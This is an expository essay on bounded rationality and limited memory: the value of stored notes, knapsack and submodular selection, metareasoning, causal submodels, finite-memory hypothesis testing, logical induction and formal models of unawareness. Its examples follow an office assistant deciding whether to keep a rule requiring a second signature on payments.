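How much the agent loses by deleting a belief depends on what it would do afterwards. Suppose the account does need a second signature and the assistant deletes the rule. If it still has a credence of 0.3 that the account needs one, it will get a signature anyway, so keeping the rule would have been worth nothing. If it has no attitude to the question, it will pay without a second signature, and the company will lose 10 units instead of the 2 that a signature costs, so keeping the rule would have been worth 8 units.

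### The value of one note

For a single note over a single day, the calculation is:

value = need probability × gain − (storage cost + search cost + interference cost)

The need probability is the chance that the agent will need the note that day, and the gain is how much better it does with the note than without it. The storage cost is what the agent gives up by filling the space, and the search cost is the time it spends finding and reading the note. Interference is how much one note hinders the use of others. Anderson gives a reason to expect some interference in *The Place of Cognitive Architectures in a Rational Analysis*. If a cue such as the word "lawyer" is connected to *n* facts, each has only about a 1/*n* chance of being the relevant one. An assistant with twenty notes headed "accounts" therefore gets less help from the heading than one with two.

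The gain from remembering something depends on the alternatives. If forgetting the door code means walking around the building, remembering it might save 5 units. If asking a receptionist for the code uses 2 units, remembering it saves only 2. An archive lowers the gain in the same way, but only for items the agent will think to look up, such as the door code.

An agent may also be able to work something out again instead of storing it. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), the computer scientist Eric Horvitz suggested storing ready-made advice for actions that are very important, very frequent or often urgent. He noted that the choice between storing and recomputing may depend heavily on the price of computer memory.

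The psychologists Anderson and Milson applied a similar calculation to human memory in 1989. According to Schooler, in *How Forgetting Aids Homo Ignorans*, they assumed that the memory system can assign each memory a probability *P* of being relevant before retrieving it. Retrieval has a cost *C*, which may include the energy the brain uses to maintain and retrieve the memory and the time it takes to search for and consider it. A useful memory brings a gain *G*. The system should go through memories from the highest *PG* − *C* to the lowest and stop when it reaches one for which *PG* < *C*.

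Anderson's early statement of the rule uses a precision cost, *C*ₚ, for looking at an irrelevant memory and a recall cost, *C*ᵣ, for missing a relevant one. The search stops when *PC*ᵣ < (1 − *P*)*C*ₚ. Adding *PC*ₚ to both sides gives *P*(*C*ᵣ + *C*ₚ) < *C*ₚ, which is the rule *PG* < *C* with gain *G* = *C*ᵣ + *C*ₚ and cost *C* = *C*ₚ. If missing a relevant memory is nine times as bad as looking at an irrelevant one, the search should stop once the next memory has less than a one in ten chance of being relevant.

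Anderson proposed that the system estimates *P* from an item's past use and from cues in the present situation. He based the past-use part on a model of library loans, in which books differ in popularity and lose popularity as they age. Each cue then multiplies the odds by its frequency when the agent needs the item divided by its frequency when the agent doesn't. Suppose the assistant needs the door code on one day in ten, so the odds are 1 to 9. It is at the side door with nobody inside on 90 percent of the days when it needs the code and on 2 percent of other days. This cue multiplies the odds by 45, to 5 to 1, or a probability of about 83 percent.

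This shows why a good retrieval rule can be a bad deletion rule. If the system passes over a memory in one search, it can still find it in the next, when the cues may be better. An assistant that deletes notes in the evening, far from the side door, must rely on the 10 percent figure alone, and it can't recover a deleted note when the cue appears.

### One free slot

Suppose the notebook has one free slot, and the assistant has to choose between the printer note and the door code note. It needs the printer note on 30 percent of days, and having it saves 1 unit each time. It needs the door code on 10 percent of days, and having it saves 5 units each time. If the burden of storage, search and interference is the same for both notes, it cancels out of the comparison.

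| | Share of days needed | Saving each time | Expected saving per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printer note | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
| Door code | 10% | 5 | 0.5 |

An assistant that keeps whatever it needs most often would keep the printer note and save 30 units over a hundred days. It would save about 50 if it instead kept whatever is worth most, which is the door code. The estimates don't need to be precise, because the door code is the better choice as long as the assistant needs it on more than 6 percent of days.

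A rule based on frequency gives the right answer when all the gains are equal. Schooler points out that most analyses in ACT-R, the model of the mind that Anderson built partly on this theory, assume the same fixed gain for every memory. That simplification is reasonable for studying how people remember lists of words, but a designer who uses the rule in an office assistant also assumes that a jammed printer matters as much as a locked door.

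Schooler also asks what would happen if the gains varied. He once played the flute so badly at a school rehearsal that his teacher told him he wasn't there to give music lessons. The embarrassment might lower the gain from remembering the episode, so the memory would have to be more likely to be relevant before the system retrieved it. For a very painful memory, the gain could be negative, and the system would be unlikely to retrieve it however easy it was to retrieve. Schooler offers this as one way to model repression and says the theory makes no firm prediction about it.

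The same calculation can lead a designer to remove a safeguard. If the designer measures the assistant's gains in invoices cleared per hour, the rule about signatures has negative value even when the notebook has plenty of room, because following it only slows the assistant down. The result depends on whose interests count, as it does in Friedman's test for junk.

### Filling a larger space

If the notebook has several free slots, the assistant can fill them with its most valuable notes. This gives the highest possible total value, provided that all the notes are the same size and the value of each doesn't depend on what else is in the notebook.

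If the notes differ in size, the assistant faces what computer scientists call the knapsack problem. Suppose ten lines are left. A supplier's address takes one line and is worth 0.2 units a day, while the instructions for closing the month's accounts take all ten lines and are worth 1 unit a day. The address is worth more per line, so an assistant that chooses notes by value per line writes it down and then has no room for the instructions.

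Such a procedure is greedy, meaning it takes whatever looks best at each step and never reconsiders. On its own it can do arbitrarily badly. But if every item would fit by itself, the assistant can guarantee at least half the value of the best possible selection by comparing its greedy selection with the single most valuable item and keeping whichever is worth more. The greedy selection fills the space with the items worth most per line, so together with the first item that didn't fit, it is worth at least as much as the best selection. Either the greedy selection or that one item must therefore be worth at least half as much as the best selection.

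Notes can also overlap. Suppose that being able to clear a paper jam or open the side door is worth 0.3 units a day each, and being able to change the toner or open the storeroom is worth 0.2 each. The assistant has two slots for three notes of the same size:

- the caretaker's phone number, which deals with the jam and the side door (0.6)
- the printer instructions, which deal with the jam and the toner (0.5)
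- the list of door codes, which deals with the side door and the storeroom (0.5)

A greedy assistant takes the phone number first. Either of the other notes then adds only 0.2, for a total of 0.8, whereas the instructions and the codes together are worth 1.0.

When notes overlap in this way, greedy selection always achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 percent, of the best possible value for a given number of slots, as Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978. Their theorem requires that an item never adds more to a larger selection than to a smaller one within it, a property called submodularity, and that adding an item never lowers the total. It therefore doesn't cover notes that are useful only together, or notes that interfere with one another so much that the notebook would be better without them.

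### Deciding how long to think

Using memory also takes effort. Before each payment, the assistant could read through the notebook, read only the page on accounts, or pay without looking. Rational metareasoning treats such steps as choices with their own benefits and drawbacks. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the examples of a driver avoiding a sudden obstacle, who should react at once, and somebody choosing a retirement plan, who should think it over.

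Horvitz's example is a program that monitors a patient in intensive care and has to decide whether to start a costly treatment. The longer the program computes, the more precisely it can estimate the probability that the patient has the condition. But the patient is gasping for breath, so an answer is worth less the later it comes. The net value of the answer rises and then falls, and the program should stop at the peak. If the patient gets worse, delay does more harm, and the program may do better by switching to a cruder method that leaves out the less important connections between propositions. The propositions the program should consider therefore depend on how much time it has.

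Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave a general definition of the value of a computation in 1991. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) uses a version in which this value is the expected improvement in the agent's decision if it performs the computation and then continues in the best possible way, minus a penalty for all the computations involved. The agent should perform the computation with the highest value, and act when none has a positive value.

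To calculate this value exactly, the agent would have to consider every possible sequence of further computations. The usual shortcut is the one-step approximation, which values each computation as if it were the last. The agent then only has to predict how much a single step of thinking will improve its plan, as *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) explains.

The one-step approximation fails in one of Callaway and colleagues' test problems. An agent must predict whether a stock will go up or down, and it wins 1 unit if right and loses 1 if wrong. Before predicting, it may buy pieces of evidence, each of which points up or down, and it begins with no idea which way they tend to point. After one piece pointing up, the agent has a 2/3 chance of being right and expects to win 1/3 of a unit. One more piece can't give it a reason to change its prediction, because at worst the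 evidence will be tied. The approximation therefore values further evidence at zero, and the agent stops, however cheap the evidence is. But two more pieces could both point down, which would change the prediction. Buying both raises the expected winnings from 1/3 to 2/5, which is worthwhile if each piece costs less than 1/30 of a unit.

An agent using the one-step approximation can go wrong only by stopping too early. *Selecting Computations* (2012) proves that whenever the approximation recommends another computation, the optimal policy does too. According to Callaway and colleagues, the approximation is optimal if each additional computation improves the decision less than the one before. It fails for an emergency manager deciding which cities to evacuate before a tornado, because it may take more than one simulation to show that a city is safe. An assistant searching its notebook would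 make the same mistake if it skipped the index because no index entry changes a payment.

Designers of AI agents have started to use this way of thinking. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies it to programs that operate a computer through its graphical interface, and treats reasoning, gathering evidence and checking results as activities that must justify the time they take. It also points out that an agent may have to act on its surroundings to get an observation. An agent that presses a button to find out what it does is in the same position as Costello with his match, and Good's theorem no longer guarantees that gathering information won't leave it worse off.

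### The regress and how to stop it

Deciding what to forget also takes effort. In the example with one free slot, an assistant that tosses a coin saves 0.4 units a day on average, and one that does the calculation saves 0.5, so the calculation gains 0.1 units a day. If the choice stands for a hundred days, the assistant can use up to 10 units on the calculation without losing overall, but if it chooses again every morning, it can use only 0.1 each time. To know these limits, it must already have some idea of the values it is about to calculate. Forming that idea takes effort too, so the assistant must also decide how much effort to put into that, and so on.

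*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* explains why moving up a level doesn't help. Choosing computations optimally takes a great deal of computation at the next level up, partly because each level has more states and actions to consider. In practice, many quick, imperfect updates often work better than one optimal update.

Horvitz remarks in a footnote that the designer will have to use experience or a rule of thumb to limit the effort spent on metareasoning, because otherwise the analysis never ends. An assistant might, for instance, get ten seconds each evening to decide what to delete. This stops the regress, but the choice of ten seconds doesn't come from the theory.

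Callaway and colleagues let the agent learn from practice instead. Their program estimates the value of a computation from two quantities that are easier to calculate: the benefit of deciding after one more step, which is usually too low an estimate, and the benefit of knowing everything, which is usually too high. It combines these with the penalty for computing and, in larger problems, the benefit of knowing everything about the matter at hand. It finds the best weights by trial and error. On the stock problem, it scored within about 5 percent of the optimal policy. At the penalties where gathering more than one piece of evidence was best, it scored about 20 percent higher on average than the one-step approximation.

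That is good evidence that learning can replace explicit metareasoning when the agent practices on a well-defined problem and finds out how well it did. An agent learning what to forget often lacks this feedback. For example, if it forgets a rule and then makes a payment that breaks it, the payment counts as a success unless somebody notices.

Another answer, bounded optimality, defines rationality for programs instead of single decisions. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) describes this standard, under which a program is bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on the same hardware would do better. Some program always meets the standard, and it need not justify its own operations while it runs. A fixed rule such as "never delete anything about payments" could be part of the best program for a small office assistant, even though the assistant never works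 out why the rule helps.

Bounded optimality stops the regress for the agent, but a designer still has to find the program. She too has limited time and doesn't know exactly what the agent will face. However, she can do the work once, in advance, and spread the effort over everything the agent later does.

### Which variables belong in a model of the world

An agent that reasons about causes also has to decide which causes to consider. This is one form of the frame problem, a puzzle in philosophy and AI about how a mind uses what is relevant without going through everything that isn't. Icard and Goodman (2015), in *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem*, quote Clark Glymour's version: given an enormous amount of stuff and a task that uses some of it, "what is the relevant stuff for the task?"

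Icard and Goodman suppose that a person's causal knowledge forms one very large Bayesian network, which they call the full model. To answer a question, the person uses a submodel that leaves out some of the variables. The best submodel *P*\* is the one that minimizes

KL(*P* ‖ *P*\*) + *c*(*P*\*)

where *P* is the full model and *c* is the cost of using the submodel. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how far the submodel's answer is from the full model's answer, and is zero when the two agree. A variable that would make no difference to the answer, given the evidence, should always be left out, because leaving it out saves effort and loses nothing.

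In one of their examples, you see that Mary is wearing cycling gloves and wonder whether she has her bicycle with her. The gloves suggest that she is going cycling, but she might be wearing them because she has lost her usual pair. Suppose each of these causes has a probability of one half and always produces its effects, and that any effect also has a 5 percent chance of occurring by itself. In the full model, the probability that Mary has her bicycle is 0.673. If you leave out the possibility that she lost her usual gloves, it rises to 0.955, an error of 0.594 bits.

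This is a large error, but it may not matter. Both models make the bicycle more likely than not, so an agent that always gives the more likely answer will say yes with either model and be right 67.3 percent of the time. Icard and Goodman consider an agent that guesses by drawing a single sample from its model, so it says yes with whatever probability the model assigns to yes. With the full model it is right 56 percent of the time, and with the submodel nearly 66 percent, because the exaggerated probability makes it say yes more often. Averaged over many settings of the probabilities, leaving out the lost gloves reduced such an agent's payoff by about 0.024 units, with a correct guess worth 1 unit, so the extra variable would be worth including only if it took very few resources.

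The example shows that an inaccurate model can be a sensible choice, but a yes-or-no guess is an easy test. Icard and Goodman note that the submodel may do harm when the agent needs a trustworthy degree of confidence or has to make fine distinctions. The submodel would lead you to pay up to 95 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if Mary has her bicycle, when the ticket is worth only 67 cents. An assistant that pays invoices without asking whenever it is 90 percent sure they are in order would make the same kind of mistake if it relied on such a submodel.

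In their most extreme example, the full model is infinite. Air pressure is high or low each day and stays the same overnight with probability 0.9. The sky, sunny or cloudy, matches the pressure with probability 0.8. In principle, a forecast for tomorrow depends on the sky on every past day. But if the penalty for each extra day in the model is equivalent to losing 0.02 bits of accuracy, the best submodel covers only three days, or one or two for weather that changes more quickly.

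Icard and Goodman admit that their analysis takes a "god's eye" point of view. To calculate a submodel's error, you have to know the full model's answer, and a mind that could work that out wouldn't need the submodel. They leave open how a person finds the right submodel while reasoning.

Nobandegani and Psaromiligkos (2017), in *The Causal Frame Problem*, propose a procedure that needs no such overview. They object to any method that collects everything relevant before starting to reason, since the reasoner might never finish collecting. In their procedure, she collects as she reasons. She starts from the variable she is asking about and steps back to its direct causes, then to their causes, using her knowledge of the order in which things happen. After each step she calculates the lowest and highest answers that anything further back could produce.

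Suppose the reasoner applies this procedure to the weather example, and every day so far has been sunny. If she goes back only to today's pressure, the probability of high pressure tomorrow could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. If she includes today's sky and goes back to yesterday's pressure, the range narrows to between 0.35 and 0.88. Going back one more day narrows it to between 0.64 and 0.87. High pressure is now the more likely outcome whatever happened earlier, so if she only needs to know which outcome is more likely, she can stop the infinite search after three steps.

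This gives the reasoner a practical way to apply the idea behind the value of information. She can stop retrieving when nothing left in her model could change her action, and she can tell this without retrieving the rest. The guarantee covers only what is in the model. If the assistant has deleted the rule about signatures, the range it calculates for the risk of a payment may be narrow but too low.

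Icard and Goodman's formula has the same limit when used as a forgetting policy. They choose a submodel for one question and leave the full model intact for the next. Mary's lost gloves may be worth ignoring when you wonder about her bicycle, but not when you are choosing her a birthday present. An agent that permanently deletes variables would have to add up the resulting errors over all the questions it might face later.

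### Where the numbers come from

The main objection to all these calculations is that their inputs are beliefs. To work out what a note is worth, the assistant needs to know how often it will need the note, how much it will gain and what resources keeping the note will use. It may have no beliefs about any of these, and storing the estimates takes up memory too. Horvitz recognized this problem. He wrote that the axioms of probability and utility don't specify which propositions to represent, and that in many projects engineers simply asked experts to list the relevant ones.

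One reply is that an agent can have the right habits without having the beliefs. On Anderson's account, human memory is adapted to how often people need different kinds of information, so nobody has to estimate need probabilities consciously. Critics have called such explanations "just-so stories", in which the theorist makes up an environment to fit the data. Anderson (2025) grants in the encyclopedia article *Rational Analysis* that most models of this type lack hard evidence about the environments people live in. Memory is a partial exception. He and Schooler measured how often words recurred in *New York Times* headlines, since reading a headline makes a person recall what its words refer to, and found a pattern that resembled the one the theory assumes. Later work with Twitter messages and Reddit comments led to a revised model and more precise predictions.

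These measurements answer the objection for need probabilities, at least roughly, because a researcher can count how often a word comes up. They don't answer it for gains, because a headline shows that readers had a use for a word that day, but not how much worse off they would have been if they had forgotten it.

Another reply is that rough numbers are often enough. The assistant only has to know that it needs the door code on more than 6 percent of days, not that the figure is exactly 10 percent. It also doesn't need a separate gain for every note. In Horvitz's medical example, a physician specifies in advance how quickly an answer loses value for each class of emergency. A designer could similarly assign one high gain to all rules about payments. The assistant could then apply that gain to any rule it recognized as being about payments, even one the designer had never heard of.

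The estimates can still go wrong in a way that the agent cannot correct. An agent that judges need by past use, as Anderson proposes, has a record of when it retrieved a note, but not of when it should have and didn't. If the assistant overlooks the rule about signatures when handling five payments, those payments count as cases where it didn't need the rule. Its estimate of the need probability then falls, and the rule moves closer to deletion.

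## Theorems about agents with limited memory or awareness

The calculations so far assume that the assistant either keeps a note whole or deletes it. It could also keep a rough credence, such as "probably needs a second signature", instead of a list of every payment that the bank accepted or returned. Information theorists have proved how much accuracy an agent loses when it compresses its evidence like this. Logicians and economists have proved results about agents that can't work out everything their beliefs imply, or that can't consider some propositions.

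### Telling two coins apart

Suppose a coin lands heads either 60 percent or 40 percent of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. An agent watches the tosses for as long as it likes and keeps guessing which coin it has. With unlimited memory, it could count heads and become almost certain. Now suppose its memory can be in only *m* different states, and after each toss it must choose its next state using only the current state and the toss. Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, proved that its long-run probability of error can't be lower than

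*P*\* = [2√(π₀π₁γ^(*m*−1)) − 1] / (γ^(*m*−1) − 1)

Here π₀ and π₁ are the initial probabilities of the two hypotheses, and γ measures how informative single observations can be. The likelihood ratio of the first coin to the second is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for heads and 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.667 for tails, and γ is the larger ratio divided by the smaller, or 2.25. With equal initial probabilities, the formula for these coins simplifies to 1/(1 + 1.5^(*m*−1)).

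| Memory | States | Lowest long-run error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| 1 bit | 2 | 40% |
| 2 bits | 4 | 22.9% |
| 3 bits | 8 | 5.5% |
| 4 bits | 16 | 0.2% |

An agent with five memory states will misidentify the coin at least 16.5 percent of the time, even after a billion tosses. To explain this limit, Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, divide how often the agent is in each state with one coin by how often it is there with the other. When the states are ordered by this ratio, the ratio grows by a factor of at most γ from one state to the next. Here γ is 2.25, so over the four steps between five states the ratio can grow by a factor of at most 2.25⁴, or about 25.6. If the agent treats the two coins alike, its odds in its most confident states are at most the square root of this, about 5 to 1, which is a confidence of 83.5 percent.

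An agent with five states can arrange them in a row, move up on heads and down on tails, and guess from its position. It is wrong 27.5 percent of the time, because it spends too long in the middle, where its guesses are poor. If it starts in the middle and stops for good when it reaches either end, it is wrong 31 percent of the time. Hellman and Cover's solution is to make the agent leave an end state only rarely. It moves back toward the middle only if the toss points that way and a random draw with a very small chance of success also allows the move. As that chance shrinks, the error rate approaches 16.5 percent without reaching it.

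The theorem assumes that the agent follows the same rule at every step. Berg and colleagues describe how an agent with a clock can avoid this limit. In a method that Cover published earlier, one bit records the current guess and the other records whether the current run of heads or tails is unbroken. The agent tests for longer and longer runs, and changes its guess only when a whole run succeeds. If the lengths are right, only the true coin keeps producing successful runs, so the agent eventually settles on the right answer. But the agent has to know how long the current run should be, and that number grows without bound. The clock stores that number, which gives the agent unlimited memory beyond the two bits.

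Random draws also save memory. *On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) showed that for any memory size there are problems on which every agent with that much memory but no random draws does hardly better than guessing, while an agent with two states and random draws is almost always right. But *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* (Hellman, 1972) proved that for any one problem, a fixed number of extra bits makes up for the lack of random draws, however large the memory.

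*Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Managoli and Prabhakaran, 2026) extends the limit to a coin controlled by an adversary. Before every toss, the adversary sees all the agent's past memory states and chooses the chance of heads, within a range that depends on which hypothesis is true. If the ranges are 60 to 70 percent and 30 to 40 percent, the paper's theorem gives the same lowest error as for fixed coins of 60 and 40 percent, so the adversary gains nothing by watching the agent's memory.

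### Dividing memory among questions

Hellman and Cover's formula is for an agent with one question to answer, but it also bears on which questions to track. Suppose an agent has four bits of memory and four unrelated coins to identify, and keeps a separate counter for each coin it tracks. If it gives each coin one bit, it makes 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 errors on average. If it gives three bits to one coin and one bit to another, and guesses on the other two, it makes 0.055 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.455. Two bits each for two coins is almost as good. The agent makes fewer errors by ignoring half the coins because the first bit it gives a coin improves its accuracy less than the second or third.

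The formula applies only if γ^(*m*−1) is at least as large as the initial odds in favor of the likelier hypothesis. Otherwise, an agent that minimizes errors should ignore the evidence and always guess that hypothesis. Suppose one account in ten needs a second signature, so the odds against are 9 to 1, and the assistant gets clues about an account that are as informative as the coin tosses. With three memory states, γ² is only about 5, so no state can make it more likely than not that the account needs a second signature. The assistant should therefore assume that no account needs one. Adding a fourth state reduces the error rate only from 10 percent to 9.9 percent.

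This result depends on counting both kinds of error equally. If a missing signature is nine times as bad as an unnecessary one, the two hypotheses carry equal weight in the calculation, and the agent should track the clues even if it has only two memory states.

Losing memory can also make a solvable problem practically unsolvable when data are limited. Berg and colleagues describe a theorem by Ran Raz about learning a secret string of *d* bits. Each observation picks out a random set of positions in the string and reveals whether the number of 1s there is odd or even. An agent with room for about *d* observations can store them and solve them as a system of equations. Raz proved that an agent with less than *d*²/25 bits of memory needs at least 2^(*d*/25) observations. For a string of 1,000 bits, an agent with about a million bits of memory can solve the problem from roughly a thousand observations,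 but one with less than 40,000 bits needs over a trillion. Each observation is useful only in combination with the others, so no single observation the agent discards is important.

### How a good small memory produces biases

An agent that follows Hellman and Cover's advice ignores nearly all evidence against its view once it reaches an end state. *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (Wilson 2003), a draft of an article published in 2014, uses this behavior to explain several biases that psychologists have observed in people.

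In Wilson's model, a person receives signals about which of two states the world is in, and after each signal there is a small chance that she must make a decision. She has *N* memory states and gets a payoff of 1 if she decides correctly. Wilson proves that if *N* is at least three and the chance of having to decide is close to zero, a person following the best memory rule almost never leaves the two end states. A person who understood her rule would have no reason to deviate from it, because she can't tell how many signals she has seen.

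With three states and signals as informative as the coin tosses, she starts in the middle and moves to an end after one signal. Her confidence there should be 69 percent, as if she remembered two signals in favor and none against. Someone with perfect memory would be only 60 percent confident after one signal, so she is overconfident. After a hundred signals, 60 for and 40 against, someone with perfect memory would have odds of over 3,000 to 1, but the same rule leaves her at 69 percent, so she is now underconfident.

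Two people can also move further apart after seeing the same evidence. Suppose each has four states, with state 1 most favorable to "low" and state 4 most favorable to "high". One starts in state 2 and the other in state 3, and both see a low signal followed by two high ones. The low signal moves the first person to state 1, where they will probably stay despite the high signals. The second person moves down to state 2 and then up to state 4. When signals differ in strength, a person who expects a long sequence does best to ignore all but the strongest signal on each side.

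The theorem shows that biases of this kind can come from a sensible use of limited memory. It doesn't show that people's biases do, since the model assumes that a person has found the best rule and has a long sequence of signals ahead of her. The theorem does imply that a designer can't infer from an agent's stubbornness that its memory is badly designed. The assistant might ignore a correct hint about signatures because it follows a rule that is good on average.

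### Pricing sentences over time

An agent can also lack a belief because it hasn't had time to work something out. Suppose an assistant has the complete code of its payment program. The code determines whether the program will ever pay an invoice twice, but working out the answer may take years. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow the assistant to be unsure of the answer in the meantime, because it requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of everything that follows from a belief as it is of the belief itself.

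*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces this requirement with one about betting. It treats a reasoner's probability for a sentence as the price of a share that pays a dollar if the sentence is true. Each day the reasoner sets prices, while a slow process proves more theorems. Traders look for patterns in the prices. For example, a trader might compare the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, then buy the cheaper share and sell the more expensive one. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a strategy computable in polynomial time (a standard definition of efficient computation) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

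"Logical Induction" proves that a computer program can meet this standard, and that the program's beliefs become logically consistent in the limit. The program also learns patterns before it can prove them. For example, it comes to assign a probability of about 10 percent to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, provided that no efficient method predicts such digits.

In the program they construct, the reasoner's beliefs on any day are a finite list of sentences with probabilities. Any sentence that isn't on the list gets probability 0, even if its denial isn't on the list either. So the model treats having no attitude to a claim as being certain that it is false. A sentence and its denial can't both stay at 0 forever, because a trader could buy a share in each for nothing every day, and one of each pair would pay a dollar. Every sentence or its denial must therefore eventually get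 a probability above 0, so the list has to keep growing.

The logical induction criterion doesn't tell an agent with limited memory which sentences to list first. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if somebody changes its prices on any finite number of days. So a reasoner could spend its first thousand years on digits of π instead of its payment program and still satisfy the criterion. They acknowledge that their algorithm does not "think about what to think about", which is the task of metareasoning. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

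Logical induction is more useful when it is already clear from the task which sentence needs a probability. *Math for AI safety* (2026) considers programs that read each other's code and cooperate only if they can prove, within a fixed budget, that the other program will cooperate. Such a program either finds a proof or doesn't. A logical inductor could instead give the claim "my opponent will cooperate" a probability and revise it while the search continues.

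Some critics doubt that a theory of this type can guide a real agent. A commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, a 2018 post about agents that are part of the world they reason about, points out that the traders must run in polynomial time, while the inductor that combines them may be slower. The theory then describes the benefit of a search that no practical agent carries out. Another commenter replies that exhaustive search is also impossible in chess, yet a search that looks a few moves ahead and estimates the rest plays well. The reply is fair for chess, because players have good estimates of which moves to ignore. An agent choosing what to store needs similar estimates, and logical induction doesn't supply them.

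### Testing hypotheses that promise rewards

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that faces a series of decisions. For each decision, the agent chooses an option, estimates that option's reward, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also has a set of hypotheses, each with a recommended option and a promised reward.

The agent is rational in this sense if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent expects, the agent must justify rejecting it by repeatedly following its recommendations and finding that the rewards on those tests fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

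Suppose in each round the agent can take a known sum or bet on a distant binary digit of π, which pays 1 if the digit is 1. One hypothesis always recommends taking the sum and predicts exactly that reward, so its prediction is always correct. Others always recommend betting and predict slightly less than half a unit, and betting earns at least that much on average if the digits are unpredictable. The agent can't keep rejecting any of these hypotheses, so it must learn to earn at least the larger of the two amounts, which requires betting when the sum is below a half and taking the sum when it is above.

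Oesterheld and colleagues show that a program can meet the standard by describing one that runs an auction among hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The winner pays its bid, chooses the option and collects the reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance whose total grows without limit over time, so every hypothesis can be tested again.

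This feature addresses the weakness of rules based on past use, which make a note more likely to be deleted if the agent overlooks it. The auction gives a neglected hypothesis more chances, however badly it has done, but they can take a very long time to come. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, hypothesis number *i* receives 1/(*n* × *i*²) units in round *n*. Starting with nothing, the tenth hypothesis would need about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to save half a unit, the minimum needed to compete with a rival that reliably delivers half a unit.

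Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that their agents consider only the reward from the current decision and behave sensibly only in the limit. Their guarantees concern average rewards, so they can hold despite any finite number of disasters. The agent must also have room for a growing set of hypotheses and their records, so the guarantees don't cover an assistant whose notebook is already full.

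Later work on agents that are part of their own environment has mostly concentrated on another problem, which is that a Bayesian agent can be sure of learning the truth only if the truth is among its hypotheses. This is hard to arrange when the world contains other agents as complex as the agent itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that certain idealized agents can meet this condition from the start, but it does so by giving them more resources than any real agent has, and its target prior probabilities are not computable.

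### Why standard models leave no room for unawareness

*Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, 1987) gives an early formal account of agents with missing propositions. In its model, an agent implicitly believes whatever is true in every possible world that fits its information. The agent also has a list of sentences it is aware of, and it explicitly believes only the sentences on that list that it implicitly believes. This use of "implicit" is broader than Harman's because it includes consequences the agent could never work out.

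Suppose the assistant has the information that all payments over $5,000 come from the reserve account and that payments from that account need two signatures. It then implicitly believes that a $6,000 payment needs two signatures. If that sentence isn't on its list, the assistant doesn't explicitly believe it and may make the payment with only one signature.

An agent in this model can forget in two ways. A sentence can disappear from the list while the agent's information stays the same, as when a rule is still stored in an archive that nobody opens. The agent can also lose the information itself, so that worlds in which the rule doesn't hold become possible again. The model gives no criterion for choosing which sentences belong on the list. A designer can include any sentences, even a claim without its denial.

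The list turns out to be hard to avoid. In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (1998), the economists Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini examined models in which a proposition is just a set of possible worlds and has no particular wording. They made three assumptions about an agent that is unaware of a proposition *E*:

- It doesn't know *E*, and it doesn't know that it doesn't know *E*.
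- It can never know that it is unaware of *E*.
- It is also unaware of its own unawareness of *E*.

Suppose an agent is unaware of *E*, and let *U* be the proposition that it is unaware of *E*. By the third assumption, the agent is also unaware of *U*, so by the first assumption, it doesn't know that it doesn't know *U*. But by the second assumption, the agent never knows *U*, so "the agent doesn't know *U*" is true in every possible world. In a standard model, an agent knows whatever is true in every possible world, so it does know that it doesn't know *U*. This is a contradiction, so an agent in a standard model can't be unaware of anything.

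Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini show that if an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, then an agent that is unaware of one thing knows nothing at all. This holds even if agents aren't required to know what is true in every world. Under these conditions, an assistant that had forgotten the signature rule would also know nothing about the printer.

The result shows that the received view of propositions as sets of worlds, combined with the usual model of knowledge, can't describe unawareness, not that unawareness is impossible. Fagin and Halpern's model avoids the problem because the list can include one sentence and omit another that is true in exactly the same worlds. *Interactive Unawareness* (2006), by Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper, offers another solution, which uses several sets of worlds described in more or less detail. An assistant that has forgotten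 the rule reasons with worlds that differ only in the state of the printer and the door, while an auditor reasons with worlds that also differ in their signature rules and can see what the assistant is missing.

### Regaining a dropped possibility

In *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013), Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø used assumptions about rational choice to derive a rule for how an agent should revise its credences when it becomes aware of a new possibility. The agent reduces all its old credences by the same proportion to make room for the new one. This rule concerns what the old credences should become, whereas Carr considered whether having more credences makes an agent more accurate.

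Suppose the assistant considers three possibilities about an account: it never needs a second signature, it needs one only for large payments, or it always needs one. To save space, the assistant drops the third and rescales its credences in the other two. Then the bank returns a small payment. The chance of this is 90 percent if the account always needs a second signature and 2 percent otherwise. Later somebody mentions the third possibility, and the assistant restores it with a credence of 0.2.

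| | Never | Large payments only | Always |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After dropping "always" | 0.625 | 0.375 | none |
| After the returned payment | 0.625 | 0.375 | none |
| After restoring "always" at 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| If it had never dropped "always" | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.92 |

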